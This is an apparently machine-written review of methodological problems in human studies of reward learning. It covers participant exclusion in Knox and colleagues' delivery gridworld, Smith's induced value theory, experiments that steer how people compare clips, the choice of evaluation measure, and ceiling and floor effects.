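Knox and colleagues showed participants clips of three moves from their delivery game, in which the van earns money by arriving and loses it by moving or hitting a sheep. Brick is the more expensive of the two road surfaces, a roadblock costs an extra $1 and a coin adds $1. Coins stay on the map after the van drives over them, but a coin at best cancels the cost of the move, so driving back and forth over one can't make money. If the van drives into a house or off the map, it stays where it is and the move still costs money.

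The researchers assigned the reward and expressed it in dollars to avoid the technical terms "reward" and "return". They told participants to get the best financial result for the delivery vehicle. Participants learned one or two rules on each practice map, drove twice on the real map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

The purpose was to test two models of how people compare segments. Under the partial-return model, people add up the dollars inside each clip. Under the researchers' own model, which others later took up for language models, people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving:

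segment regret = V(start) − (dollars earned in the clip + V(end))

V is the most the van can still earn from a cell. On the six-cell map, V is $7 at the start. Moving right onto the roadblock costs $2 and leaves $9 to earn, so its regret is 7 − (−2 + 9), or 0. Moving down costs $1 and leaves $7, so its regret is 7 − (−1 + 7), or 1. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer moving down, because it costs less, while the segment-regret model predicts that they will prefer moving right.

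Knox and colleagues designed the task so that participants could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best one from most cells. They thought many common tasks were like this. Hitting a sheep is obviously bad, but choosing between a shortcut over bricks and a longer road with a coin takes arithmetic. The difficulty also made the test harder for their own model, which assumes that people recognise the best driving. If the best move had always been obvious, the model might have done well for a reason that would not apply to harder tasks. If bad moves had been hard to spot too, the answers might have been too close to random to test either model.

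### From 143 participants to 50

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had completed at least 100 jobs on the site and had an approval rating of at least 99%. After the comparisons, they took a seven-question quiz, with one point per question and half a point for some partly correct answers. The questions covered the goal, what happens when the van meets a house, a sheep, a roadblock or bricks, and whether driving into a roadblock or onto bricks is ever a good choice.

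Knox and colleagues removed everyone who scored below 4.5. They chose this cut-off from a histogram of the scores, trying to set a high standard without losing too much data. They also removed anyone who had ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not.

The quiz removed 58 of the 143 participants, and the sheep check removed 35 of the remaining 85. That left 50 people, 35% of the original group, who gave 1,812 usable answers. Good records on Mechanical Turk clearly did not guarantee that people would understand the task.

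Knox and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted the answers of these 50 people, using cross-entropy loss, on which lower scores are better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Segment regret | 0.573 |

A model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 56% would have a loss of 0.573, and one that gave 54% would have a loss of 0.620, so segment regret predicted the answers modestly better. If many participants answered "same", neither model could have come close to zero, because the lowest possible loss on those answers is 0.693.

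The researchers also fitted a more flexible model, with separate weights for the dollars earned in a clip, the value of the cell where it ended and the value of the cell where it began. Its loss was 0.548. With the weight for dollars set to 1, the weight was 0.94 for the ending cell's value and 0.53 for the starting cell's value. Participants therefore considered where the van ended up, but paid less attention to where it had started than the segment-regret model assumes.

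Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, a simple way to represent inattention, did not improve any of the models. Perhaps few of the remaining participants clicked at random, or the models' ordinary noise already accounted for those who did.

The better predictions mattered most when data were scarce. Rewards learned under either model always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but with fewer answers, those learned under the segment-regret model did so more often.

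### What the exclusions protect

The best reason for removing confused participants is that the study tested two models of how people choose when they have a particular reward. Someone who has misunderstood the rules is not acting on the assigned reward, so even a good model of choice may predict their answers wrongly. Keeping these participants would have made the results depend partly on how well people read the instructions.

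But the quiz was better at catching general confusion than a single wrong belief. A participant who thinks vans get stuck at roadblocks, and that hitting one is never a good choice, would lose two points and pass with 5. Someone who thinks the only goal is to reach the destination, whatever it costs, would lose one point and pass with 6. Both participants' consistently wrong answers would stay in the data.

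Such answers can also favour one choice model over the other. On the six-cell map, a participant who expects the van to get stuck will prefer moving down, which is also what the partial-return model predicts for someone who fully understands the rules. Removing confused people may therefore have increased the advantage of segment regret, and any confused people who passed the quiz may have reduced it. The result applies to people who understand the task, and most of the original 143 participants did not meet the researchers' standard for understanding it.

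Unlike the quiz, the sheep check uses the same answers that the researchers went on to analyse, and a single slip is enough to fail it. Suppose an attentive participant sees ten pairs in which only one van hits a sheep, and presses the wrong key 5% of the time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Participants saw random selections of pairs, so some may have had more chances to fail than others. A check like this removes some careful people as well as careless ones, and makes those who remain look more reliable than they are. Experimenters could avoid this by allowing one error or by using extra pairs that they leave out of the analysis.

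Choosing a cut-off after seeing the data is riskiest when the researchers already know how it changes the result, because they could then pick, perhaps without meaning to, the score that gives their own model the biggest lead. A histogram of quiz scores does not show which model is ahead, so the method that Knox and colleagues describe is less open to this bias. It still let them decide how strict to be after seeing how many people each standard would exclude. A preregistered cut-off would have removed that freedom, but it might have been badly placed. A cut-off of 6, for example, might have left too few people for a useful test. A small pilot could have helped them choose a sensible cut-off before the main study, and reporting the losses at several cut-offs would show how much the choice mattered.

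After seeing results, Knox and colleagues made another decision, and it worked against their own model. With the first batch of answers, the partial-return model learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves. They therefore collected a second batch, using pairs they expected to help that model, and included both batches in the results. Because they explain why they did this, readers can easily see that the change favoured the partial-return model.

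Excluding participants who misunderstand the task can hide a difference between demonstrations and comparisons that matters to users. If confused people demonstrate badly but can still judge complete routes, removing them makes demonstrations look better than they would be for the public. Ghosal and colleagues allowed unlimited questions and practice, which improve people's understanding instead of selecting those who already have it. This is harder to do online, but an experimenter could give the quiz before the comparisons and send people back to the instructions when they get a question wrong.

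### A study that kept 95% of its participants

By contrast, Mirenzi and Admoni's 2027 conference paper, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, excluded few participants. The study recruited people online through Prolific, another site for online participants, and kept 101 of the 106 who completed it. The other five were excluded for taking more than 100 minutes.

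Their participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They dragged the objects into two arrangements, one better than the other, and the robot learned from the pair. Each task came with a picture of the correct arrangement, so participants had no scoring rule to memorise, and the objects went where they dragged them. This makes the goal and the way things move much harder to misunderstand than in a gridworld with sheep, bricks and roadblocks.

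The difference between 95% and 35% also depends on what each team checked. A time limit removes people who left the computer, but it doesn't remove people who misunderstood the task. The paper describes a tutorial but no comprehension quiz, and participants could have misunderstood the setup because a simulated second teacher also taught the robot, out of their sight. In some conditions, the robot then showed participants a pair of arrangements to indicate what it had already learned. Participants had to explain in their own words what each pair indicated before continuing, but they could also answer "not sure".

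The robot ended up closer to the true reward when it chose statements to correct the participant's likely misconceptions about what it knew than when it made no statements. The effect was small, at 0.30 standard deviations. Participants who misread the statements could have diluted it, but without a comprehension score we can't tell how many did, so keeping nearly everyone is not evidence that nearly everyone understood. A method tested on the dinner table would also be tested on different people from one tested on the delivery map, because the dinner table study kept nearly all its participants and the delivery map study kept a selected third.

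### What people think their feedback means

A participant can understand the map and the goal and still be wrong about how the machine will use their feedback. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs. In their main example, an owner wants a dog to follow a path to the house and keep out of the flowerbeds.

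An owner might give the dog a treat for every step in the right direction. If the dog takes a treat to mean "that was correct", it will learn the path. But suppose the dog wants as many treats as possible, and the path is three steps long. Going into the house earns three treats, while stepping forward and back earns one treat every two steps indefinitely, so the dog never goes inside. Ho and colleagues call such a profitable loop a positive reward cycle. To remove it, the owner has to reward the dog only for entering the house, or punish each step back enough to cancel the treat.

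People who think the dog is trying to collect rewards should avoid these loops, or remove them once the dog starts going back and forth, but people who use rewards as messages have no reason to. Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments: one with feedback on single actions, one with a dog programmed to improve over time, and one in which participants taught real learning algorithms, some of which were designed to maximise the rewards. In all three, participants were strongly inclined to use rewards as messages.

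These participants may understand the map correctly, so a quiz about it would not reveal that what they mean by a reward differs from how the algorithm uses it. An experimenter who trains a machine to maximise the sum of participants' rewards might conclude that people are bad at teaching with rewards, even though an algorithm that treated the same rewards as messages could have learned the task.

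Experts make a similar mistake. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how experts in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small grid task. A reward given only for success is often hard for an algorithm to learn from, so designers tend to replace it with one that gives more guidance along the way. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation separately. But the algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole run, so the rewards they wrote could specify the wrong task.

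On the delivery map, a designer might add $5 for every move that ends beside the destination, because that is a good place for a van to be. The van could then make more money by circling the destination than by arriving, even though the designer, like the dog's owner, judged each step sensibly.

Booth and colleagues also found signs that experts tailored their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. A reward that works with one algorithm may fail with another. Written rewards may therefore do badly in a comparison with demonstrations even if the designers knew what they wanted, because the designers wrote them one step at a time or because the experimenters trained the final machine with a different algorithm.

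### Inferring what a participant believes

Researchers could also keep participants with wrong beliefs in the study and have the algorithm infer those beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act almost optimally in the world as they imagine it. It uses the Boltzmann model but replaces the reward with Q, the total reward a person should expect after an action, given where they believe it will lead. A driver who thinks roadblocks trap vans has a low Q for driving into a roadblock, even if they know it costs only $1.

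The person first performs tasks with known rewards, and the algorithm looks for the rules of movement that would make their actions most sensible. It then uses those rules, instead of the real ones, to infer the person's reward on a new task. A single known task is not enough, because any action makes sense if the person believes it leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule out that explanation.

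On a map like the six-cell one, the known task could make the long way round cost an extra $20. A participant who thinks a roadblock costs $5 would then drive through it, while one who thinks it traps the van would still go round. Their demonstrations, which looked the same before, would now differ.

Reddy and colleagues tested inferring rewards on a grid with simulated users who had false beliefs about how movement worked. A standard algorithm failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but learned them accurately when it had an estimate of those beliefs. An algorithm that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

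They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, this time using the estimated beliefs to help people play rather than to infer rewards. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average of 6.42 for understanding how to complete the task, but only 2.75 for whether the game carried out their intended actions. Participants flew as if gravity were weaker than it was, and their actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. To help them, the algorithm worked out where each key press was meant to take the craft and substituted an action that would take it there. With this help, participants landed more often and crashed less, and their rating for intended actions rose to 5.25.

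Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower, so the participants may not have believed that it was. The assistance helps both kinds of player, but better instructions would help only those who hold the false belief.

The method is hard to use on an unfamiliar grid because it assumes that participants' beliefs are fixed and that they know the rewards in the first stage. But participants in a short session are still learning the rules. And if a participant mistakenly thinks that a roadblock costs $5, the algorithm may wrongly attribute their detours to a false belief about movement. Experimenters would therefore still need to check that participants understand the goal before using their actions to infer what else they have misunderstood.

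## Assigned rewards and participants' own preferences

Participants can misunderstand the goal only if someone else has set it. In the delivery game, the experimenters assigned the rewards, so they could tell when an answer was wrong. When participants say which of two simulated drives they would rather take as a passenger, they have no scoring rule to misread, but nobody can check their answers.

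Grid studies mostly assign the reward, as the delivery game did, while driving studies mostly use participants' own preferences. If a method does well on a grid and badly in a driving simulator, the cause may therefore be the source of the reward rather than the task.

### Paying people to want something

Economists had to solve a similar problem before they could run markets in a laboratory, because a theory of prices makes predictions only if the researcher knows how much each buyer values the goods. Vernon Smith's solution, called induced value theory, was to have the experimenter set those values. For example, the experimenter might promise to pay a buyer $3 for one unit of an imaginary good. A buyer who gets the unit for $2.50 keeps 50 cents, so they should be willing to pay anything up to $3.

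Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, used this method in two markets, with 27 and 47 people, in which demand rose from one trading period to the next. Theory predicted that prices would stay below the level at which supply equals demand, but they had risen above it by the fifth period in one market and the sixth in the other. Smith knew that level because he had set every buyer's value and every seller's cost, and he would not have known it if people had valued the goods for their own reasons.

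Smith first set out the idea in 1976, and in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982) he listed five conditions:

- **Nonsatiation:** if two options differ only in how much money they bring, people choose the one that brings more.
- **Salience:** participants' earnings depend on what they do, and they know how.
- **Dominance:** the earnings outweigh anything else participants care about in the task, such as effort or boredom.
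- **Privacy:** participants know only their own earnings, so envy and generosity don't affect their choices.
- **Parallelism:** what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it, wherever similar conditions apply.

The first four conditions lead participants to act on the assigned values during the experiment, and parallelism concerns whether the results apply elsewhere. Smith paid traders an extra 5 cents for each trade, in case the profit alone did not make trading worth the effort.

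### A gridworld against Smith's conditions

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the delivery game and its assigned reward in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They paid participants a fixed fee of $3.75, $5 or $7.50, depending on the experiment, aiming for about $15 an hour.

Participants would presumably take more money over less, as nonsatiation requires, but the dollars the van earned were not real money. Salience fails because participants earned nothing extra for better answers. Dominance also fails because the van's earnings gave participants no financial reason to make an effort, and a fixed fee pays the most per hour to whoever finishes fastest. Privacy holds because participants did not see what anyone else earned. Further experiments are needed to test whether parallelism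 holds.

Smith still saw value in such studies. He pointed out that people may enjoy a high score for its own sake, which works as well as money if they always want a higher one. He also thought that asking people to act as if profits were real could be informative, but that the results were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task. This variation is a problem for comparisons across tasks. If participants work out which route is better only out of goodwill, they may give up sooner on a complicated map than on a simple one, and a method that needs more arithmetic will then do worse there relative to other methods.

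Experimenters could easily pay people for good demonstrations by giving them a share of the van's earnings. Paying for good comparisons of short clips is harder, because the experimenter first has to decide which answer is correct. The clip that earns more money may not show the better driving, so by offering a bonus for correct answers, the experimenter would be telling participants whether to judge by earnings or by driving. Comparisons of complete routes from the same starting point avoid this problem, because the route that earns more also shows the better driving.

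In *Method in Experiment* (2002), Smith notes that an experiment that tests a theory also relies on assumptions about the experiment itself, for example that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions clear. The same applies to experiments that test methods of teaching a machine. If comparisons do badly in a study with fixed pay, they may be a poor method, or participants may have had too little reason to think about them.

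### One reward, different answers

Even participants who know the reward and want to follow it have to decide how to apply it to a short clip. They might add up the dollars earned in the clip (partial return) or judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible (segment regret). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the reward the same and tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model, whereas researchers usually look for the model that best fits what people do.

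They tried this in four main experiments, each with one group that they steered towards partial return, one that they steered towards segment regret, and a control group:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, while 42 people in the control group saw only the clips. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers.
- **Training.** Ten people per group took part. The steered groups learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs with feedback on 12 of them, and then judged 50 pairs on a different map without any numbers. The question on the screen also named the quantity they had learned.
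- **Training on one grid and judging on another.** Ten new people per group had the same training, then learned a space game with different prices. A move cost $5, or $15 through asteroids, and the goal was to reach Earth.
- **Rewording the question.** Nine people per group had no special training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

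To measure the effect, the researchers checked how often people's answers matched a version of the model that never makes mistakes:

| Share of answers matching the model | Partial return: control group | Partial return: steered group | Segment regret: control group | Segment regret: steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
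| Training, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had a significant effect for both models, as did training them in the same game. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In the new game, people trained in partial return kept using it, but people trained in segment regret answered no differently from the control group.

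The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired participants. Those who learned regret found it harder to focus than those who learned partial return, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). The researchers also suggest that there was less room for improvement because the control group already matched segment regret 73% of the time, and this explanation seems at least as likely.

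They also reworded the question on a grid with tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random, again with ten people per group. With chance involved, a bad decision can have a good outcome, as when someone wins money on a lottery ticket that was not worth buying. One question asked about decision-making, and it had no significant effect in the intended direction. Another asked which path people would "prefer to start with", to draw attention to where the van ended up. It moved answers significantly in the opposite direction, towards segment regret, which judges decisions.

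#### How far to trust the shift

Training might simply have taught people the game better. The researchers reply that people who understood the reward better should have matched both models better, but in most of the experiments each group best matched the model it had been steered towards. This is a good reply, but the comprehension quiz and attention check complicate it. To get ten usable people per group in the same-game training experiment, the researchers had to recruit 11 for segment regret but 19 for each of the other groups, so the groups they compared had been screened to very different degrees.

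The significance tests also treated each answer as a separate observation, even though the answers in most groups came from only nine or ten people. One unusual participant could have skewed about a tenth of a group's data. The large effects of showing people the numbers are more reliable, since those groups had about 40 people each.

Participants did not have to agree with a rule to follow it. After the same-game training, people who had learned segment regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, while people who had learned partial return rated theirs at 4.2. Both groups' answers still matched their rule about 75% of the time. A close match between people's answers and a model may therefore show that people are doing as they were told.

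People trained in the partial return model gave answers that matched it far more often than the control group's did, but in the original game the algorithm learned worse rewards from their answers. Most pairs showed two clips of three moves each. Adding $1 to the value of every move adds $3 to both clips, so answers about these pairs cannot show whether driving costs money or earns it. If the algorithm wrongly infers that driving earns money, the van will avoid arriving. The learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 computer-generated answers about pairs in which one van arrived early.

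These experiments show that participants' answers can vary even when the reward is fixed. With the same task, reward and algorithm, a study could find that comparisons work better than demonstrations under one wording of the question and worse under another. To attribute a result to the task, an experimenter therefore also has to keep the question and the training constant.

### Judging success without a true answer

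Researchers who study people's own preferences have to replace regret with ratings of the machine's behaviour or accuracy in predicting held-out answers. These substitutes measure different things and can rank methods differently.

They did disagree in Wilde and colleagues' two online studies of the slider, which had 18 and 14 participants. Participants taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink the way they liked, including which drink it served, how fast it moved and whether it carried the drink over a pan. Each person gave ten answers with the slider and ten by choosing between two movements, with an "about equal" option. Participants then rated the best movement under each learned reward from 1 to 5 and answered ten more slider questions for the prediction test.

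| | Prediction score (closer to zero is better) | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First study, random questions: slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First study, random questions: plain choice | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second study, informative questions: slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second study, informative questions: plain choice | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider gave much better predictions than plain choice in both studies (p < .001). Ratings were slightly higher for plain choice in one study and for the slider in the other, but neither difference was significant. Participants also found plain choice easier. Whether a researcher had reason to prefer the slider would depend on whether they had collected predictions or ratings.

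The prediction test used slider questions, which may have favoured the slider. People differ in how far they push a slider to express the same strength of preference, and an algorithm can learn this habit more easily from slider answers. Wilde and colleagues checked for this by testing predictions on three slider answers and three plain choices per person from the first study. The slider still did better (p < 0.05), so the format probably does not explain its whole lead, although half of this test was still slider answers.

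The scores are also a poor guide to how good the predictions were. Giving each of the slider's 21 positions the same probability would score about −30 over ten answers with natural logarithms, or −44 with base-2 logarithms. In both studies, the rewards learned from plain choices did worse than that. The prediction test ranked the methods clearly, but it partly measured how badly plain choices predict the use of a slider.

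Ratings have a different weakness, because participants saw only one movement per method, the one the learned reward ranked first. Their ratings cannot show whether the reward is right about the other movements, which matters if the robot later has to choose between two mediocre ones. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten answers were enough to find a movement people liked under either method, while the slider gave the robot more information about the rest. Some differences can still appear in ratings. In the first study, the average rating for the slider was 4.2 when the algorithm chose informative questions and 3.6 when it chose random ones (p ≈ .05).

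### A known reward can also mislead

Researchers who assign a reward don't need these substitutes, but they still have to choose what to measure. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) use simulated users with known true rewards to show how this choice can go wrong.

In their example, a robot drives to a goal, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. One learned reward gives the two features weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both are equally close to the user's weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But the robot has to turn these weights into a path, and small changes in the weights can lead to a very different one:

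| True reward lost | Learned weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | Learned weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First goal location | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Second goal location | 0.17 | 0 |

Comparing only the weights would show a tie, while measuring the reward lost would show a clear winner, but the winner would depend on where the experimenter had put the goal. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that both kinds of measure can be arbitrarily misleading in the worst case. They also tested how common the problem is by drawing users, weights and situations at random. The average correlation between how well a set of weights did in one situation and in another was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks, a task that used movements from the slider studies.

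Regret on a single map is therefore weak evidence about a method even when the true reward is known, particularly in driving and navigation. Testing on many maps helps, and Ratner and colleagues used 100 new ones. This is harder in a study of participants' own preferences, because a person has to watch and rate the robot's behaviour in every new situation.

### Answering as a teacher

People may also change their answers because they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two papers by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024 and 2025) as evidence that this happens often. On their account, people sometimes override their own judgment to teach the machine the norms they think it should have.

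Participants' "own preferences" can mean what they enjoy or how they think a system should behave. Suppose a passenger likes a fast ride but thinks that automated cars should drive slowly. If the experimenter asks which ride they prefer, they may pick the fast one, but if they know that their answer will train a car that other people use, they may pick the slow one. Neither answer is a mistake. But if researchers train a method on the slow answers and then test it by asking the same passenger how much they enjoyed the ride, they will conclude that the method failed, even though it learned what the passenger was trying to teach.

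The way a person gives feedback may affect how much they feel like a teacher. Someone who drives a simulator as usual may forget that a machine will learn from the drive, while someone who answers many questions about what a car should do is less likely to forget. If so, even a perfect algorithm would learn different things from demonstrations and comparisons. An experimenter could test this by telling only half the participants that their feedback will train a machine.

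D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) conclude more broadly, in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, that preference labels are survey measurements rather than direct observations of stable preferences, which makes modelling preferences a matter of survey design. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues endorse this conclusion. Survey researchers expect the wording of a question to affect the answers, and they test several versions before relying on one. The experiments with reworded questions suggest that reward-learning researchers should do the same.

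An assigned reward is useful for testing how the wording of a question affects people's answers. If people who are teaching their own preferences answer differently after a change in wording, the new wording may have changed what they want or only how they express it. With an assigned reward, researchers can be fairly sure that people's goal stayed the same.

### Which design can rank the methods

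Studies with assigned rewards can rank methods by how accurately people convey a goal they already know. That ranking is the relevant one for engineers with a written specification and for paid raters who follow a company's guidelines. Passengers and people with a robot at home have no specification, so they have to work out what they want as well as convey it. A method that is good for conveying a goal may be bad for working one out.

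The driver in the earlier example wants to be driven 2.5 seconds behind the car ahead but habitually drives closer. After ten inputs, comparisons therefore had a smaller typical error than demonstrations (0.63 seconds against 1.00). Now suppose an experimenter assigns the distance by offering the driver points for staying 2.5 seconds behind. If the driver can do this apart from the usual random error, habit no longer affects the demonstrations, and their typical error falls to 0.3/√10, or 0.09 seconds. If the error of comparisons stays at 0.63 seconds, demonstrations are now much more accurate, although only the source of the reward has changed.

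The bias can also go the other way. Participants with an assigned reward have to remember a list of reward values, whereas people asked what they like can simply say so. If the list is long, an assigned reward may make both demonstrations and comparisons look worse than they would be in ordinary use, and the effect will be larger for whichever requires more calculation.

When critics called an experiment unrealistic, Smith would ask whether the theory under test covers the missing feature, and whether evidence from outside the laboratory shows that it matters. He pointed out that physicists tested relativity during solar eclipses, and nobody complains that eclipses are untypical. Knox and colleagues can defend their assigned reward in this way, because they were testing how people judge clips under a known reward. An assigned reward can't be defended this way in a study meant to show that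 comparisons are better for teaching cars, because that claim is about people's own wishes. Basu and colleagues also found that people drive differently from how they want to be driven, although this evidence comes from a simulator and not from the road.

Studies of participants' own preferences address the claim that matters to users, but their rankings of methods are less reliable. The best ones have each person use both methods and rate the resulting behaviour in several new situations, without knowing which method produced it. If researchers also test how well the methods predict participants' answers, they should include questions in each method's format. When ratings and predictions disagree, as they did for the slider, the study can support a claim about ratings or about predictions, but not a general claim that one method is better.

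Researchers could also have the same participants teach an assigned reward and then their own preferences, using the same task and methods. If demonstrations worked better than the other methods for the assigned reward but worse for people's own preferences, the participants' skill would be unlikely to explain the difference, as long as practice and fatigue had not changed it. The study would also show whether calibrating people on known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues do, works for their own preferences.

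Some preferences are simple enough to check directly. Before teaching the robot, participants in Wilde and colleagues' study filled in a form saying what they wanted for each of the five factors, such as which drink. The researchers used the form only to encourage consistent answers, but it could also be used to check part of the learned reward. If someone asked for orange juice and the learned reward makes the robot bring milk, the method got that part wrong, whatever rating the person gives.

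## Tasks too easy to tell methods apart

Even if participants understand the task and the reward suits the question, a study cannot rank two methods when the task is so easy that both score close to the maximum (a ceiling effect) or so hard that both score close to the minimum (a floor effect).

Suppose demonstrations and comparisons tie in three studies, at 98, 55 and 2 points out of 100. The ties at 98 and 2 could easily have occurred even if one method was much better than the other. Only the tie at 55 is good evidence that the methods are equally good, because either could have scored much higher or lower, but even that tie means little if the margin of error is 20 points.

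The ceiling may be lower than the top of the scale. If a learning algorithm scores only 70 when it has the true reward, two methods that both score 69 are at the ceiling. The floor may also be above zero, since a person who guesses between two options is right half the time. Researchers therefore have to measure both the ceiling and the floor.

### Where the experimenter stops

Whether a task is too easy depends partly on how much feedback participants give. Suppose a machine's score after n answers is:

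score = 100 × (1 − exp(−n/k))

Here k is 10 for method A and 20 for method B, so B always needs twice as many answers as A to reach the same score.

| Answers | Method A | Method B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 39.3 | 23.9 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 77.7 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.7 |

An experimenter who stops after 10 answers will conclude that method A is much better than method B, and one who stops after 100 will report a tie. Each conclusion is right for some users, since someone teaching a household robot may give up after 10 answers, while a company that pays for thousands will do equally well with either method. But an experimenter who reports only the tie omits that A reached 90 points after about 23 answers and B after about 46.

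Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern when they compared two ways of choosing comparison questions for Half-Cheetah, the simulated running body. One picked pairs at random, and the other picked pairs on which several versions of the learned reward disagreed. When the algorithm started with 50 answers and then asked for more, the disagreement rule scored 41.6 and random choice 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 starting answers. They suggest that 25 answers were too few to reveal useful disagreements, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without carefully chosen questions. They used only three training runs per setting, so the pattern could be due to chance.

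### People who need no help

Some tasks are too easy to tell methods apart because people do them almost perfectly under any condition. Ghosal and colleagues' participants made so few mistakes in comparisons that there was little for calibration to correct. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the control group already matched segment regret 73% of the time.

The ceiling can also apply to only some participants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested an aid for choosing between written rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs by an agent that looks for food and water on a 4×4 grid, then chose which of two rewards better matched the expert's preferences. The aid was a score from −1 to 1 for how closely each reward's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's. A choice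 counted as a success if the chosen reward trained the better agent.

Participants succeeded 65% of the time without the aid, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. Both improvements over the unaided rate were statistically significant. But three of the 11 participants succeeded every time without help, so the other eight averaged (11 × 0.65 − 3)/8, or 52%, which is barely better than guessing. If those three stayed perfect with the aid, the other eight rose to about 90%. A study that recruited only people like those three would have shown no benefit from the aid.

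The study also provides little evidence about whether the plot helps, because participants with the score alone were already at 93%. Time and effort can still differ measurably between conditions when success rates are too high to tell them apart. The three participants with perfect results took longer with the score and plot than with no aid, which suggests the extra information slowed them down. Across all participants, the average workload rating on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 without the aid to 1.96 with the score and 1.83 with the score and plot.

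Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then tried the aid on a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, rather than choosing between two finished rewards. The weights must differ greatly in size, so setting them all equal doesn't work. Agents trained on the final rewards of the six people who had the aid landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who did not (one-sided p = 0.042).

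The harder task left room for improvement, but four of the five people without the aid almost always failed it. The group's average success rate was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of 0.20 × √5, or 0.45. That is the largest standard deviation possible for five success rates with that average, and it requires one rate close to 1 and the other four close to 0. If one more person had succeeded without the aid, the group's average would have doubled.

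The aid's benefit was still visible because the other group scored well above the floor. But the floor would hide any difference between two weak methods, since a reward that brings the lander down safely just beside the pad scores the same as one that makes it crash. When the researchers later tested rewards learned by algorithms, they also counted safe landings outside the pad. A measure like this would give partial credit to people who tune a reward nearly right.

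### Behaviour that happens by accident

A machine may do what a person wants even if the method failed to convey it. Suppose a method conveys a preference in a share p of runs, and when it fails, the machine satisfies the preference by accident in a share c. Then:

observed success = p + (1 − p) × c

The gap between two methods is therefore their true gap multiplied by (1 − c), where c is the accident rate. If one method conveys the preference 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points when accidents never happen. At an accident rate of 20%, the methods score 84% and 44%, a gap of 40 points. At 90%, they score 98% and 93%, a gap of 5 points.

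Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, studied two tasks that differ in this way. They had a language model write rewards from descriptions of how an agent should do its job. One method produced a single "flat" reward for the agent's individual actions. The other produced a "hierarchical" reward, with one part for choosing the next subtask and another for carrying it out. The researchers kept only the rewards that still led the agent to complete its task.

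In Rescue World, the agent was supposed to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. In Kitchen, it was supposed to chop salad ingredients in a particular order. When the researchers trained agents without mentioning these preferences, one of the five runs in Rescue World satisfied the delivery preference perfectly, but none in Kitchen satisfied the chopping preference. Thirty people, half for each task, then watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the preferences:

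| Average rating | Hierarchical | Flat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type at a time | 4.76 | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 4.47 | 1.70 | 2.77 |

Qian and colleagues say the gap is larger in Kitchen because chopping in the right order takes extra steps and so rarely happens by accident. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. To write a flat reward for Kitchen, the language model had to infer from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and it succeeded only once. That difficulty could also explain the low rating. The researchers report no test of whether the two gaps differ, and with 15 raters per task the difference could be due to chance.

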